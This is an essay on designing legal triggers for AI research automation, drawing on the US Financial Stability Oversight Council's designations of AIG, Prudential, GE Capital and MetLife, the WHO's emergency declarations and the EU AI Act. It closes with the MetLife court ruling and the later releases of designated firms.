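# Systemic-importance designation in finance and public health as models for AI research automation triggers

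## Legal triggers for AI research automation and the regimes they could copy

AI research automation means AI systems doing AI research and development work that people used to do. An automation trigger is a legal condition that activates duties or powers once that automation reaches a stated level or speed. Several recent bills and papers propose such triggers. Governments already use similar devices in finance and public health. Financial regulators decide when an insurer has become so important that its distress could threaten the whole financial system, and the World Health Organization (WHO) decides when an outbreak amounts to an international emergency.

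*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments (including writing the code), running them, and analyzing the results. Each stage can be automated to varying degrees, from a model that suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that carry out entire projects. A law triggered by research automation therefore needs an indicator, meaning a measured quantity used in deciding whether the law applies, such as the share of research tasks done by AI.

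Suppose a statute required a company to report monthly to a government agency if its AI systems had carried out at least half of its research tasks over the past quarter. The indicator is the share of tasks done by AI, the trigger is that share reaching one half, and the duty is the monthly report. A legislature could attach heavier duties to the same trigger, such as having outside reviewers examine each new model before the company used it for its own research, or making the company reserve part of its computing power for safety research.

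In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) include reporting and outside review among the measures policymakers should consider. (They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.) They mention allocating computing power only as one form of public support for safety research, alongside tax incentives and prizes. They think stronger reporting and auditing duties make most sense for companies whose systems are at the frontier of AI research ability, or above some meaningful threshold of it. A frontier test would always cover some company, even when the frontier is harmless, whereas an absolute threshold might cover ten companies or none.

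A company could hand most of its research to AI without advancing any faster, if each further improvement took more effort to find or if experiments had to wait for computing power. Chan, Winter and colleagues regard the evidence on these frictions as preliminary and mixed, though on balance consistent with a large acceleration. A trigger tied to the level of automation responds to the suspected cause of harm and fires earlier than one tied to the speed of progress, which is closer to the harm itself.

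A legal trigger would let governments prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in, as Chan, Winter and colleagues recommend. They argue that ordinary lawmaking would be too slow once automated research accelerated AI progress. Imposing heavy duties now, however, would delay useful research while the danger remained hypothetical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that duties beginning at a model's public release would miss the risks of automated research, which a company can carry out with unreleased models.

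### Why the question is live

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). An early version had 1,171 signatures, and Willison (2026) recorded 1,324 by August 2. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

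The letter asked for tools that, as *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes them, would give the option to slow development if that ever becomes necessary. It sets no threshold and names no agency that would apply one. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, examined the letter's premises and found empirical support for rapid movement toward full automation. It found the claims about the dangers, and about pacing as the remedy, harder to measure and more dependent on qualitative argument. IFP's own proposals would turn "pacing" into a set of thresholds.

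The signatories went to the government because competition puts each company, and each country, under pressure not to slow down alone. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) likens this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, but all of them end up worse off. A legal trigger could help if it bound all the rivals at once, since none would lose ground by complying. If it took effect company by company, it could hold back the leader while the others caught up.

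The letter described expectations, and OpenAI published estimates that autumn. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) set out the company's aim of safely building an automated AI researcher. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated how often its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, finish research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% unaided in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

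These are striking increases for seven months, but they would make an awkward trigger. A 40% threshold would have been met by October for the shorter tasks but still not for the longer ones. The kind of work matters just as much. From August to mid-October, the estimated success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

OpenAI also noted that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the figures do not isolate a change in ability. The percentage would rise without any improvement in the models if staff learned to pick tasks that agents are good at, and it could stay flat while the models improved a great deal if staff delegated harder work. A success rate on delegated tasks is also not a share of all research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes OpenAI's view that humans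 are "still central to AI development". Anthropic instead measures how much of its research work AI leads.

### Two errors and three ways to decide

A trigger can fire when it isn't needed, which is a false alarm, or fail to fire when the danger is real, which is a miss. A false alarm costs money and delays research, including some on safety or medicine. It may also make people slower to respond to the next alarm. After a miss, the duties don't take effect in the situation the legislature wrote them for, and a trigger that fires too late has practically the same result. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that the opportunity to act may end once an intelligence explosion begins.

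The trade-off has a simple form. Let *p* be the probability, given the current reading of the indicator, that automation has become dangerous enough to warrant the duty. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. Firing has the lower expected cost when (1 − *p*)*F* is less than *pM*, which is to say when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a miss would do nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the trigger should fire at a probability of 10%. If the two errors would do equal harm, it should wait for 50%. Nobody knows these harms precisely for AI, but the right threshold still depends on the duty being triggered. A monthly report is a light burden, so a reporting trigger can have a low threshold, while a rule that takes computing power away from other work needs stronger evidence. Moving the threshold reduces one type of error only by increasing the other, so reducing both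 requires a better indicator.

People who disagree about AI risk can still agree on a threshold, even though they will put very different values on *p* and *M*. A skeptic who expects automation to stall gives up little by accepting strict duties that apply only at a level the skeptic thinks no company will reach.

Either an official or a fixed rule still has to turn the indicator into a decision. Under a fixed rule, the duty begins when the indicator crosses the threshold. Companies can anticipate the duty and plan for it, and officials have little room to favor particular companies. But a fixed rule is only as good as its indicator. In the example of the statute with a threshold of one half, a company at 49% has no duty, and it has a strong incentive to redefine "task" to stay below the threshold.

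Free judgment avoids this by letting officials weigh whatever seems relevant, including evidence nobody foresaw when the legislature wrote the law. It also lets them hesitate or act because of political pressure. Chan, Winter and colleagues fear, for example, that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow research at every company except a favored one.

Guided discretion lies between the two. A published indicator suggests an answer, and an official may depart from it but must explain why. This requirement distinguishes guided discretion from free judgment, because outsiders can compare the explanation with the indicator and object. Under a presumption, the law treats a condition as met once a threshold is crossed, unless the regulated party shows otherwise. The company therefore has to prove that it deserves an exception, whereas under guided discretion the official has to justify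 one. This difference could be large for AI research, since companies hold most of the evidence.

Many of these systems end in a designation, a formal decision that places a named firm, model or event under special rules. A trigger can also work without a designation, since a statute could automatically bind every company above a certain number. A company that disputed the number would then have no decision to appeal.

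### Five questions and five regimes

Chan, Winter and colleagues do not say where thresholds should be set, noting only that the choice involves important trade-offs. Financial and public health authorities have had to decide this in practice, and five questions show how their answers differ.

1. *What do the authorities measure?* It matters as well who supplies the data. OpenAI's percentages come from the company that a trigger would burden.
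2. *Who decides?* It may be one official, a committee that votes, or nobody, where a formula does the work. The choice affects how fast a decision comes and whom people can blame for it.
3. *What follows?* The consequence may be a report, a supervisor, a demand for more capital, or only advice. Firms have more reason to fight a decision the more it costs them.
4. *How can the affected party contest it?* A hearing before the duties begin protects the firm better than a lawsuit afterwards, but it also gives the danger time to grow.
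5. *How does it end?* Some decisions lapse unless officials renew them, and others last until officials lift them. This may be the hardest question to carry over to AI. Outbreaks die down and credit booms turn, but the share of research done by AI may never fall back, in which case an exit that depends on a falling indicator would stay shut.

The US Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a body of regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary, can designate a nonbank financial firm, such as an insurer, as a systemically important financial institution (SIFI) if its distress could threaten the financial system. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, then supervises the firm.

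The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, in which central banks and bank supervisors agree on common standards, publishes a formula that scores large banks on their size, connections and complexity. Each year, banks that score high enough count as global systemically important banks (G-SIBs) and must hold extra capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything.

The countercyclical buffer is extra bank capital that national authorities require as credit builds up and release in times of stress. Their common guide is the credit-to-GDP gap, which measures how far a country's ratio of private credit to gross domestic product is from its long-run trend. Authorities may depart from this guide.

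Under the International Health Regulations (IHR), the treaty rules on the spread of disease, the WHO's Director-General can declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) after consulting a committee of outside experts. The Director-General then issues recommendations, which governments have no legal duty to follow.

The European Union already has a regime of this kind for AI. A general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can designate other models. Companies that provide these models must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

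## How the US Financial Stability Oversight Council designates a firm

Several of the firms that deepened the 2008 financial crisis were not banks. Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers traded securities, American International Group (AIG) sold insurance, and none of them faced federal supervision comparable to a bank's. Congress could have responded with bank-style rules for every financial firm above a certain size. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 it instead created FSOC and gave it the power to pick out individual firms, which the Congressional Research Service, in *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025), describes as a compromise. (The service does research for Congress.)

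### The test in section 113

Section 113 of the Act covers nonbank financial companies, meaning those with at least 85% of their revenue or assets related to financial activities. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority to require supervision and regulation of certain nonbank financial companies*, FSOC may designate such a company on either of two grounds. The first is that "material financial distress" at the company could threaten US financial stability. The second is that the nature, scope, size, scale, concentration, interconnectedness or mix of its activities could threaten that stability, even if the company is financially sound.

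Under the first ground, the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) supposes that a company is failing and asks whether this "could" threaten financial stability. FSOC's *Authority To Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2012) defined material financial distress as imminent danger of insolvency or default, and a threat to financial stability as an impairment of lending or markets severe enough to do significant damage to the broader economy. FSOC also assumed the failure would occur during general financial stress and a weak economy, when the effects would be worst. The test therefore depends mainly on how bad a failure would be, and much less on how probable it is.

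When deciding whether to designate a company, FSOC must consider ten factors. Four concern the company's finances: its leverage (how much it has borrowed relative to its owners' capital), its off-balance-sheet exposures, its financial assets, and its liabilities, including any reliance on short-term funding. Two concern its importance as a source of credit, one for households, businesses and governments, and the other for low-income, minority or underserved communities. The remaining four are its dealings with other significant financial firms, the extent to which it manages assets rather than owning them, the nature and mix of its activities, and how much regulation it already faces. FSOC may also consider any other risk-related factor.

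The Act does not assign weights to these considerations. It also does not list the costs and benefits of designation among them, and in 2012 FSOC gave that as its reason for not doing a cost-benefit analysis of each case.

FSOC has ten voting members: the Treasury Secretary, the heads of eight federal financial regulators, and an independent insurance expert appointed by the President. Designating a firm requires the votes of two thirds of the voting members then serving, or seven votes when every seat is filled. The Treasury Secretary, who chairs the Council, must be among those in favor and so has a veto. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against, because the threshold depends on how many members are serving, not how many vote.

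The Federal Reserve supervises a designated company and holds it to stricter standards on capital, liquidity and risk management. The company must undergo stress tests and submit a plan for its own orderly failure. Under the U.S. Code, the Federal Reserve can also take enforcement action against the company as if it were the parent of a bank. If the company also has nonfinancial businesses, the Federal Reserve may require it to put its financial activities into a separate holding company.

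FSOC can recommend some of these standards but writes none of them, so its members vote on whether a company should face stricter standards before they know what those standards will be. The Federal Reserve proposed the stricter standards for insurers but did not finalize them, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### The screen

FSOC approved a three-stage procedure in April 2012. The first stage uses numerical thresholds. A company moves on to stage 2 if it has at least $50 billion in assets and meets at least one of five other thresholds.

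| Indicator | Threshold | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Total consolidated assets (always required) | $50 billion | Size |
| Credit default swaps on the company, which pay out if it defaults | $30 billion, gross face value | How many institutions its failure might affect |
| Derivative liabilities, the amount it owes on contracts that have moved against it | $3.5 billion | Ties to trading partners |
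| Total debt | $20 billion | Ties to lenders |
| Ratio of assets to equity | 15 to 1 | Leverage |
| Debt due within 12 months, as a share of assets | 10% | Dependence on short-term funding |

A hypothetical insurer has $60 billion in assets, $6 billion in equity, $5 billion in debt (of which $1 billion falls due within a year), $4 billion in derivative liabilities and no credit default swaps written on it. Its leverage is 10 to 1 and its short-term debt is under 2% of assets, so it is well below most of the thresholds. It still goes forward because its derivative liabilities exceed the threshold for that measure. A firm with $49 billion in assets does not go forward, even with leverage of 30 to 1, because it falls below the asset threshold.

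The asset threshold matches the one Dodd-Frank then used for stricter rules on bank holding companies. To set the other thresholds, FSOC looked at how the figures were distributed among large financial firms and at what had happened in the crisis. The debt threshold would have flagged Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers and the mortgage lender Countrywide. The leverage threshold would have flagged those three and another mortgage lender, IndyMac. This is useful evidence about whether the thresholds miss risky firms, but it comes from the same crisis that prompted the law, and it doesn't measure how many sound firms the thresholds would also flag. Flagging sound firms matters less at this stage than it would later, because a company that meets the thresholds only gets a closer look.

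FSOC had considered more elaborate versions, including one that weighted various measures by importance. It preferred simple thresholds because they were more transparent and relied less on subjective assumptions. The thresholds also use data that FSOC can get from public accounts and other regulators, so a company can usually work out its own result. A regulator of AI research automation would have no comparable audited figures.

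The Financial Stability Oversight Council reserved the right to examine any nonbank financial company, even one that did not meet the screen's thresholds, partly because it had little data on hedge funds and private equity firms. It planned to rerun the screen every quarter and review the dollar thresholds at least every five years. It refused to tie those thresholds to inflation or economic growth because it thought an automatic adjustment might produce thresholds that no longer indicated a threat.

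### Where the arithmetic stops

In stage 2, FSOC studies each remaining company using public information, information regulators already hold, and anything the company volunteers. It sorts the ten statutory considerations into six categories. Size, interconnectedness and substitutability (whether other firms could quickly take over the company's services) help show how much damage the company's distress would do. Leverage, liquidity risk and maturity mismatch (such as funding long-term investments with loans due next month), and existing regulatory scrutiny help show how vulnerable the company is. The second group partly brings likelihood back into the assessment, but FSOC sets no minimum that a company has to reach.

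FSOC then asks how distress would spread, and names three main channels:

- *Exposure.* Lenders, trading partners, investors or customers lose so much that they get into serious trouble themselves.
- *Asset liquidation.* The company has to sell assets quickly, which pushes down prices and hurts other firms that hold the same things or borrow against them.
- *Critical function or service.* The company stops providing something that markets depend on and that nobody else can readily supply.

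The first two have some connection to the numbers in the screen. For the third, FSOC expected to study each company separately, without a general measure. It did not believe the final decision could be reduced to a formula, and it declined to say how much weight it would give particular measures.

Companies that still cause concern enter stage 3, where the procedure becomes much more formal:

1. FSOC sends the company a notice of consideration and allows at least 30 days for a written response. The Office of Financial Research, a data and research office in the Treasury, generally collects confidential information from the company.
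2. FSOC tells the company when the evidence is complete. It then has 180 days to propose a designation, or it must begin again with a new notice.
3. Two thirds of the members, including the chair, vote for a proposed designation, and FSOC explains its reasons to the company in writing.
4. The company has 30 days to request a hearing, which FSOC must schedule within another 30. The hearing is private, and in writing unless FSOC agrees to hear oral testimony.
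5. FSOC takes a final vote under the same rule within 60 days of the hearing, or within 10 days if the company does not want one. It publishes the result only if it designates the company.

A designated company has 30 days to sue, and the court decides only whether the designation was arbitrary and capricious.

FSOC's procedure falls slightly short of guided discretion because FSOC doesn't have to explain every departure from what the screen suggested. It must justify a designation to the company and report its basis to Congress. If it drops a company in stage 2, however, it doesn't have to explain why to anyone, and the company may never learn that it was under review. This secrecy is meant to avoid alarming investors, which news of an investigation could do. As a result, outsiders can check whether FSOC designated a company it shouldn't have, but they have almost no way to check whether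 it dropped one it should have designated.

### AIG, a designation without a fight

In April 2012 the Treasury Department said FSOC would work to make its first designations that year, but FSOC did not make them until July 2013. By October 2, 2012, AIG had disclosed that it had received a notice of consideration (Insurance Journal, 2012), so stage 3 alone took about nine months.

The Financial Stability Oversight Council (2013) did not identify which thresholds AIG had crossed when it published its reasons, but AIG clearly met the screen's criteria at the end of 2012. The corporate debt it held, about $152 billion, was alone three times the asset threshold, and it owed $48.5 billion, more than twice the debt threshold.

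FSOC cited several measures of how exposed others were to AIG. The company had more than 18 million US life insurance and retirement customers, and it held derivatives with a face value of about $215 billion, with counterparties that included large global banks. Credit default swaps on AIG and its leasing subsidiary totaled $70 billion. FSOC accepted that each institution's exposure might be small but argued that the total was large enough to destabilize markets.

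The argument about asset liquidation starts with AIG's life insurance policies and annuities, many of which let customers withdraw their money early with little or no penalty. If AIG were in distress, large numbers of customers might do so at once. The life and retirement business held few highly liquid assets compared with what customers could withdraw, so it might have to sell corporate bonds and other assets that are hard to sell quickly. Prices would fall, and customers of other insurers might panic and withdraw their money too. A temporary halt to withdrawals could protect AIG's assets, but FSOC thought it might also spread the panic.

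AIG provided critical services as the country's leading commercial insurer, with policies covering 98% of Fortune 500 companies. FSOC thought competitors would struggle to replace some of its specialized coverage promptly. AIG's complexity added to the concern, since it operated in 130 countries and the state funds that protect policyholders had never dealt with the failure of a life insurer that large.

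Some considerations had little effect on FSOC's decision to designate AIG. FSOC thought that other managers could take over AIG's asset management business, and it found that AIG was not an important lender to underserved communities. The Federal Reserve already supervised AIG because AIG owned a savings bank, but it did not apply the stricter standards that designation would bring. AIG could also have ended that supervision by giving up its status as the owner of a savings institution.

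Each link in this reasoning is plausible, but the published document has no estimate of how many customers would leave, how far bond prices would fall, or how much the economy would lose. The numbers describe AIG at the end of 2012, and FSOC relied on judgment to conclude from them that AIG could pose a national threat. FSOC added that it had not found AIG to be in distress. AIG did not contest the proposal, and the vote on July 8, 2013 was unanimous, according to FSOC's *Resolution Approving Final Determination Regarding American International Group, Inc* (2013).

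FSOC designated General Electric Capital Corporation (GE Capital) in the same month. GE Capital was a lender that used short-term funding, and FSOC's guidance describes heavy reliance on such funding as a typical reason a company might have to sell assets quickly. GE Capital is the only nonbank FSOC has designated that was not an insurer.

### Prudential, and what the dissenters wanted to know

Prudential Financial, another large insurer, requested and received a written and oral hearing. On September 19, 2013, FSOC designated it by seven votes to two, with the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission recused. Seven votes was the minimum needed. The Financial Stability Oversight Council's *Resolution Approving Final Determination Regarding Prudential Financial, Inc* (2013) includes the dissents, which are a good guide to the questions the statutory test leaves open.

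Edward DeMarco, acting director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, noted that no large financial institution had more than a trivial part of its capital at risk in Prudential. The Council's majority had added these small exposures together and judged the total dangerous. DeMarco thought the same exposures could equally show that the risk was spread widely enough to do little harm. He would have kept Prudential in stage 2 and continued to study it.

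The Council's independent insurance expert went further, arguing that if small exposures become a threat when added up, then any sufficiently large company is a threat, although FSOC had said that size alone was not the test. He also objected that the asset liquidation argument required millions of policyholders to cash out at once and all of Prudential's insurance subsidiaries to fail together, a scenario for which he saw no precedent. Insurers can defer some payments, and regulators can halt withdrawals. He found no data or models connecting Prudential's distress to significant damage to the economy.

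John Huff, the state insurance commissioners' nonvoting representative on FSOC, complained that the council was treating policyholders like bank depositors. People who cash in a life insurance policy may face taxes and surrender charges, and they lose the guarantees they have paid for.

How far these objections succeed depends on what "could pose a threat" requires. The Act lets FSOC assume that the company is in distress, so Prudential's good health doesn't rule out designation. But the Act doesn't tell FSOC to assume that nearly every customer then runs. On this point the dissenters seem to have the stronger argument, because the majority needed some reason to think that a run on that scale was realistic. The lack of a precedent doesn't settle the question. According to the insurance expert, the majority took it to mean that the state protections were untested, whereas he thought it showed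 that state regulation worked. An AI trigger with similar wording would face the same problem, since nobody has observed an intelligence explosion.

All the members had accepted similar reasoning about AIG ten weeks earlier, though the cases differed. The government had rescued AIG in 2008, and FSOC relied on all three channels for AIG but only on exposure and asset liquidation for Prudential. AIG had also raised no objection, so the weaknesses in the reasoning may have received less attention.

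The insurance expert also complained that FSOC had considered only the first ground, distress, and had not examined whether any of Prudential's activities were dangerous in themselves. The decision therefore gave Prudential no indication of what to change. FSOC designated one more nonbank, the insurer MetLife, in December 2014, and a court overturned that designation.

### Acting before the hearing

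The ordinary procedure suits dangers that develop slowly. For faster ones, the 2012 rule lets FSOC waive or modify the notice and hearing requirements when this is "necessary or appropriate" to prevent or mitigate a threat posed by the company. This requires the same two-thirds vote, including the Treasury Secretary's, and FSOC must consult the company's main regulator.

FSOC must inform the company within 24 hours of granting the waiver. The company then has 10 days to request a hearing, which FSOC must schedule within 15 days of the request. FSOC must make a final decision on the waiver within 30 days of the hearing, so the review ends at most 55 days after the company receives the notice. In an ordinary case, up to 120 days can pass between a proposed designation and the final vote, after the months spent in stage 3.

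The exception removes only procedural delay. FSOC must still find that the company meets one of the two statutory grounds, and designation still requires seven votes when the Council is full. Being able to skip a hearing doesn't help if FSOC lacks the information to make that finding or if the Treasury Secretary is unconvinced.

### The designations that lasted

FSOC has a separate power to designate financial market utilities, the systems financial firms use to pay one another and settle trades. Some are clearinghouses, which stand between buyer and seller and complete the trade if one side defaults. FSOC designated eight utilities in July 2012, according to the Treasury Department's announcement of the Prudential decision. They include the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, the Options Clearing Corporation and CLS Bank, which settles currency trades. All eight designations were still in force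 in November 2025, while the four nonbank designations had all ended by the end of 2018.

The voting rule is the same, so it can't explain the difference. The criteria for utilities also call for judgment. FSOC looks at the value of the transactions a utility handles, the exposures that build up within it, its links to other systems, and how its failure would affect financial stability.

The Congressional Research Service attributes the lack of controversy over designating utilities to what designation involves. A utility keeps its existing regulator, which is the Federal Reserve, the Securities and Exchange Commission or the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. The new standards concern risk management, much like the old ones. In return, utilities get access to accounts, payment services and emergency loans at the Federal Reserve. A designated insurer, by contrast, gained a federal supervisor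 that specialized in banks, even though Congress had left insurance regulation to the states.

A less flattering explanation is that utilities have fewer ways to escape designation. FSOC must reconsider each nonbank designation every year, but the Act requires no regular review for utilities, and a utility that loses its appeal to FSOC cannot go to court. Still, a bill that passed the House of Representatives in the 2017–2018 Congress would have repealed FSOC's power to designate both utilities and nonbanks.

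Legal barriers alone probably don't explain why FSOC never lifted any of the eight utilities' designations, because it could have done so by the same vote it used to release nonbank firms. Utilities had less reason to ask for release, because designation imposed only a modest burden and gave them access to the central bank.

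## How designated firms challenged and left the US regime

None of the four nonbank designations lasted much more than five years. A judge struck down MetLife's designation, and FSOC withdrew those of GE Capital, AIG and Prudential.

### A company's rights, in order

A company has at least 30 days to answer FSOC's first notice, 30 days to request a hearing after a proposed designation, and 30 days to sue after a final one. FSOC must then re-evaluate the designation at least once a year.

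A company can sue to challenge its designation in Washington or in the district where it has its head office. The judge can only dismiss the case or order FSOC to rescind the designation, and cannot reduce the company's duties. Under the Act's arbitrary-and-capricious standard, the judge must uphold a decision that has a rational basis, even if the judge would have decided differently. But FSOC must have considered the relevant factors, and if it departed from its own stated policy, it must have acknowledged the change and given good reasons for it.

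FSOC re-evaluates each designation every year, looking mainly for material changes in the company, its markets or its regulation. It described the procedure in the Federal Register (2026), in proposed guidance that largely keeps the existing steps. If the company contests its designation, FSOC votes on whether to rescind it and explains any refusal in writing. A company can also describe changes it is considering and get feedback on whether they would help. Once every five years, it can contest the designation at an oral hearing.

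### MetLife goes to court

On July 16, 2013, eight days after designating AIG, FSOC notified MetLife that it had reached stage 3. Over the next 14 months the company's representatives met FSOC's staff 12 times and submitted more than 21,000 pages. FSOC proposed a designation on September 4, 2014, held a hearing on November 3, and designated MetLife on December 18 by nine votes to one.

MetLife sued on January 13, 2015, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which supported the company in court. Judge Rosemary Collyer heard the case on February 10, 2016 and ruled for MetLife on March 30. The designation had come 17 months after the first notice and lasted 15 months.

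The deadlines did little to speed this up, because they apply mostly to the last steps. FSOC spent nearly 14 months gathering and discussing evidence, a phase with no fixed limit, and then took 15 weeks to go from the proposal to the final vote. OpenAI's estimate of how often its agents complete two-to-four-hour research tasks doubled in seven months, so if designating an AI company took as long as designating MetLife, the designation could be based on an outdated picture of the company.

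In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, Collyer (2016) first rejected MetLife's claim that FSOC had no power over it. The Act requires 85% of a company's revenue or assets to be financial. MetLife had more than 30% of its assets abroad and argued that foreign insurance did not count toward the 85%, because the statutory definition refers to insurance "in any State". FSOC pointed out that MetLife had told the Federal Reserve the opposite in 2000, when it wanted to become a financial holding company. Collyer found that MetLife had raised some of its arguments too late and that the foreign assets were at least "related to" financial activities, which is all the Act requires.

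She then struck down the designation because FSOC had not assessed how vulnerable MetLife was, had not shown how its distress would damage the economy, and had refused to consider what designation would cost.

#### Vulnerability

FSOC had written in its 2012 guidance that three of its six categories, including leverage, were for assessing how vulnerable a company was to distress. When it designated MetLife, however, it said that all six were for assessing the *effects* of distress. Collyer called this "undeniably inconsistent".

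FSOC denied that it had changed its position. It argued that the weaknesses that make a company vulnerable also determine how its distress would spread, so it had used the three categories as intended. It also distinguished assessing vulnerability from estimating the probability of distress. It said that neither the Act nor the guidance called for such an estimate, and that requiring one would set an "unduly high and falsely precise" threshold. At oral argument, its lawyer added that if FSOC had changed its position, it had explained why.

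Collyer answered with another sentence from the guidance, where FSOC wrote that highly leveraged and lightly regulated companies were "more likely to be more vulnerable" to distress. She read this as a commitment to assess the likelihood of distress. The lawyer's fallback argument did not help, because FSOC still denied making any change and so had not explained one.

Collyer's finding of inconsistency was well supported. Her step from vulnerability to likelihood is less convincing, since a general remark about leverage does not commit FSOC to estimating any company's chance of failing, but she didn't need that step. Under the Supreme Court precedent she applied, *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), an agency must show that it knows it is changing its policy and has good reasons, but it does not have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one. FSOC could have avoided the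 problem by writing a page saying that it no longer considered vulnerability a separate question, and why.

#### Damage to the economy

FSOC's own definition of a threat to financial stability required significant damage to the broader economy. Collyer found that FSOC had assumed this damage. It had added up what other institutions had at stake in MetLife and observed that they could lose money. For instance, investors held $30.6 billion of securities backed by funding agreements, which are contracts through which an insurer borrows. FSOC did not estimate how much of this money investors would lose, which institutions would then have to sell assets, or how those sales would affect markets.

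MetLife had asked FSOC to subtract $48.7 billion to account for collateral, the assets a creditor can take if the debtor defaults. FSOC refused, arguing that creditors would sell the collateral they took, which would push down prices and hurt other holders of the same assets. In its view, collateral would only move the danger from the exposure channel to the asset liquidation channel. Collyer replied that FSOC should then have found a threat through asset liquidation, not exposure, and that it had not measured the danger in either channel. "A summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction," she wrote. FSOC itself had said that its exposure figures were not estimates of expected losses.

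Collyer treated this as a second unexplained departure from the guidance, although FSOC had not promised there to estimate losses in dollars. Her ruling on this point reads more like a finding that the evidence did not support the conclusion, as the dissenters had also argued about Prudential. There is a limit to how much evidence a court can demand about events this rare, and any estimate of the losses from a giant insurer's failure would depend on untestable assumptions about panic. Still, FSOC could have given a range and defended its assumptions, and under such a deferential standard a fairly rough estimate might have been enough.

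#### Cost

FSOC openly declined to consider the cost of designation to MetLife, which the company put at billions of dollars. It argued that the Act required a cost-benefit analysis in neighboring provisions but not for designation. It also argued that cost was not a "risk-related" factor, and that the cost was unknown because the Federal Reserve had not yet written the standards for insurers.

Collyer relied on *Michigan v. EPA* (2015). The Environmental Protection Agency could regulate power plants if this was "appropriate and necessary", and it had decided to do so without considering an estimated cost of $9.6 billion a year. The Supreme Court ruled against the agency, holding that "appropriate" naturally includes cost. The Dodd-Frank Act tells FSOC to consider any other risk-related factors it "deems appropriate", and Collyer read that phrase as also requiring it to consider cost. She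 considered cost related to risk because billions of dollars in new expenses could weaken MetLife and make distress more likely, a point FSOC had never answered.

This is the weakest part of the ruling. In the power plant case, "appropriate" governed the entire decision to regulate, but in the Dodd-Frank Act it appears at the end of a list and describes extra factors that FSOC may choose to add. Collyer's link between cost and risk also depends on her earlier conclusion that a company's vulnerability matters. If FSOC may assume the company is in distress, it is much less clear why an expense that makes distress more likely is relevant. She was more persuasive in pointing out that FSOC had counted the benefits of standards that did not yet exist while ignoring their costs.

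#### The abandoned appeal

When the court unsealed the decision, Lambert (2016) reported in *MetLife's 'too big to fail' tag is 'arbitrary, capricious'* that Jack Lew, then the Treasury Secretary, strongly disagreed with it. The government appealed in April 2016 but dropped the appeal in January 2018, a year into the first Trump administration, before the appeals court had ruled. Collyer's decision therefore freed MetLife from its designation, but it does not bind other judges, and no higher court has ruled on it.

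FSOC lost on two of the three grounds because of its own written guidance. Guided discretion should work this way, since an official's explanation is of little use if nobody can hold the official to it. But being held to its guidance also gives an agency a reason to publish less of it, or to write it so vaguely that no decision could contradict it. FSOC has since taken a middle position, saying in its 2026 proposal that the guidance is not a binding rule but that FSOC would have to acknowledge and explain any departure from it.

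### Three releases

GE Capital is the clearest case of a company changing the features that had worried FSOC. Its parent, General Electric, announced in April 2015 that it would sell most of the business. By June 2016, when FSOC rescinded the designation, GE Capital had shed more than half of its assets, relied far less on short-term funding and no longer owned a US bank.

FSOC released AIG in September 2017 by six votes to three. AIG had sold its aircraft-leasing and mortgage-insurance businesses since its designation, but it was still one of the country's largest insurers. FSOC unanimously released Prudential in October 2018, although Prudential's total assets had grown. In both cases, FSOC gave more weight than it had before to the reasons policyholders have for keeping their policies, such as surrender charges. Dissenters in 2013 had raised those reasons, but the majority had not found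 them decisive.

On one reading, designation worked as an incentive, and an empty list of designated firms is a sign of success. A company that found federal supervision expensive could escape it by becoming less dangerous, and GE Capital did so within three years. MetLife can be read the same way. In January 2016, before Collyer ruled, it announced that it would separate much of its US retail life insurance business, and it cited the regulatory burden.

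The other reading is that a new administration dismantled the regime. The two insurers' releases and the end of the MetLife appeal all came between September 2017 and October 2018, after FSOC's membership had begun to change. Prudential had not shrunk, so FSOC's change of mind explains the company's release better than anything Prudential did.

The incentive reading fits GE Capital well, although General Electric also wanted to return to being an industrial company. It partly fits AIG and does not fit Prudential. Neither reading fully explains why FSOC did not resume designations when a more sympathetic administration took office in 2021. FSOC has not designated a nonbank firm in over a decade, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*.

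CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), by the financial agencies' inspectors general, covers December 2019 to July 2024. FSOC's designations committee did not meet during that time, although its charter required quarterly meetings. FSOC explained that it had not selected any company for designation. Other committees had continued to monitor risks, and the auditors found no problem with FSOC's efforts to fulfill its mandate. They suggested changing the charter to require meetings only when a company was under in-depth review.

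The prospect of designation gives companies an incentive to restructure only if they believe FSOC might use its power. GE Capital was already designated and bearing the burden. A large insurer or asset manager today has much less reason to restructure to avoid designation, since FSOC last designated a company in 2014.

### Three rounds of guidance

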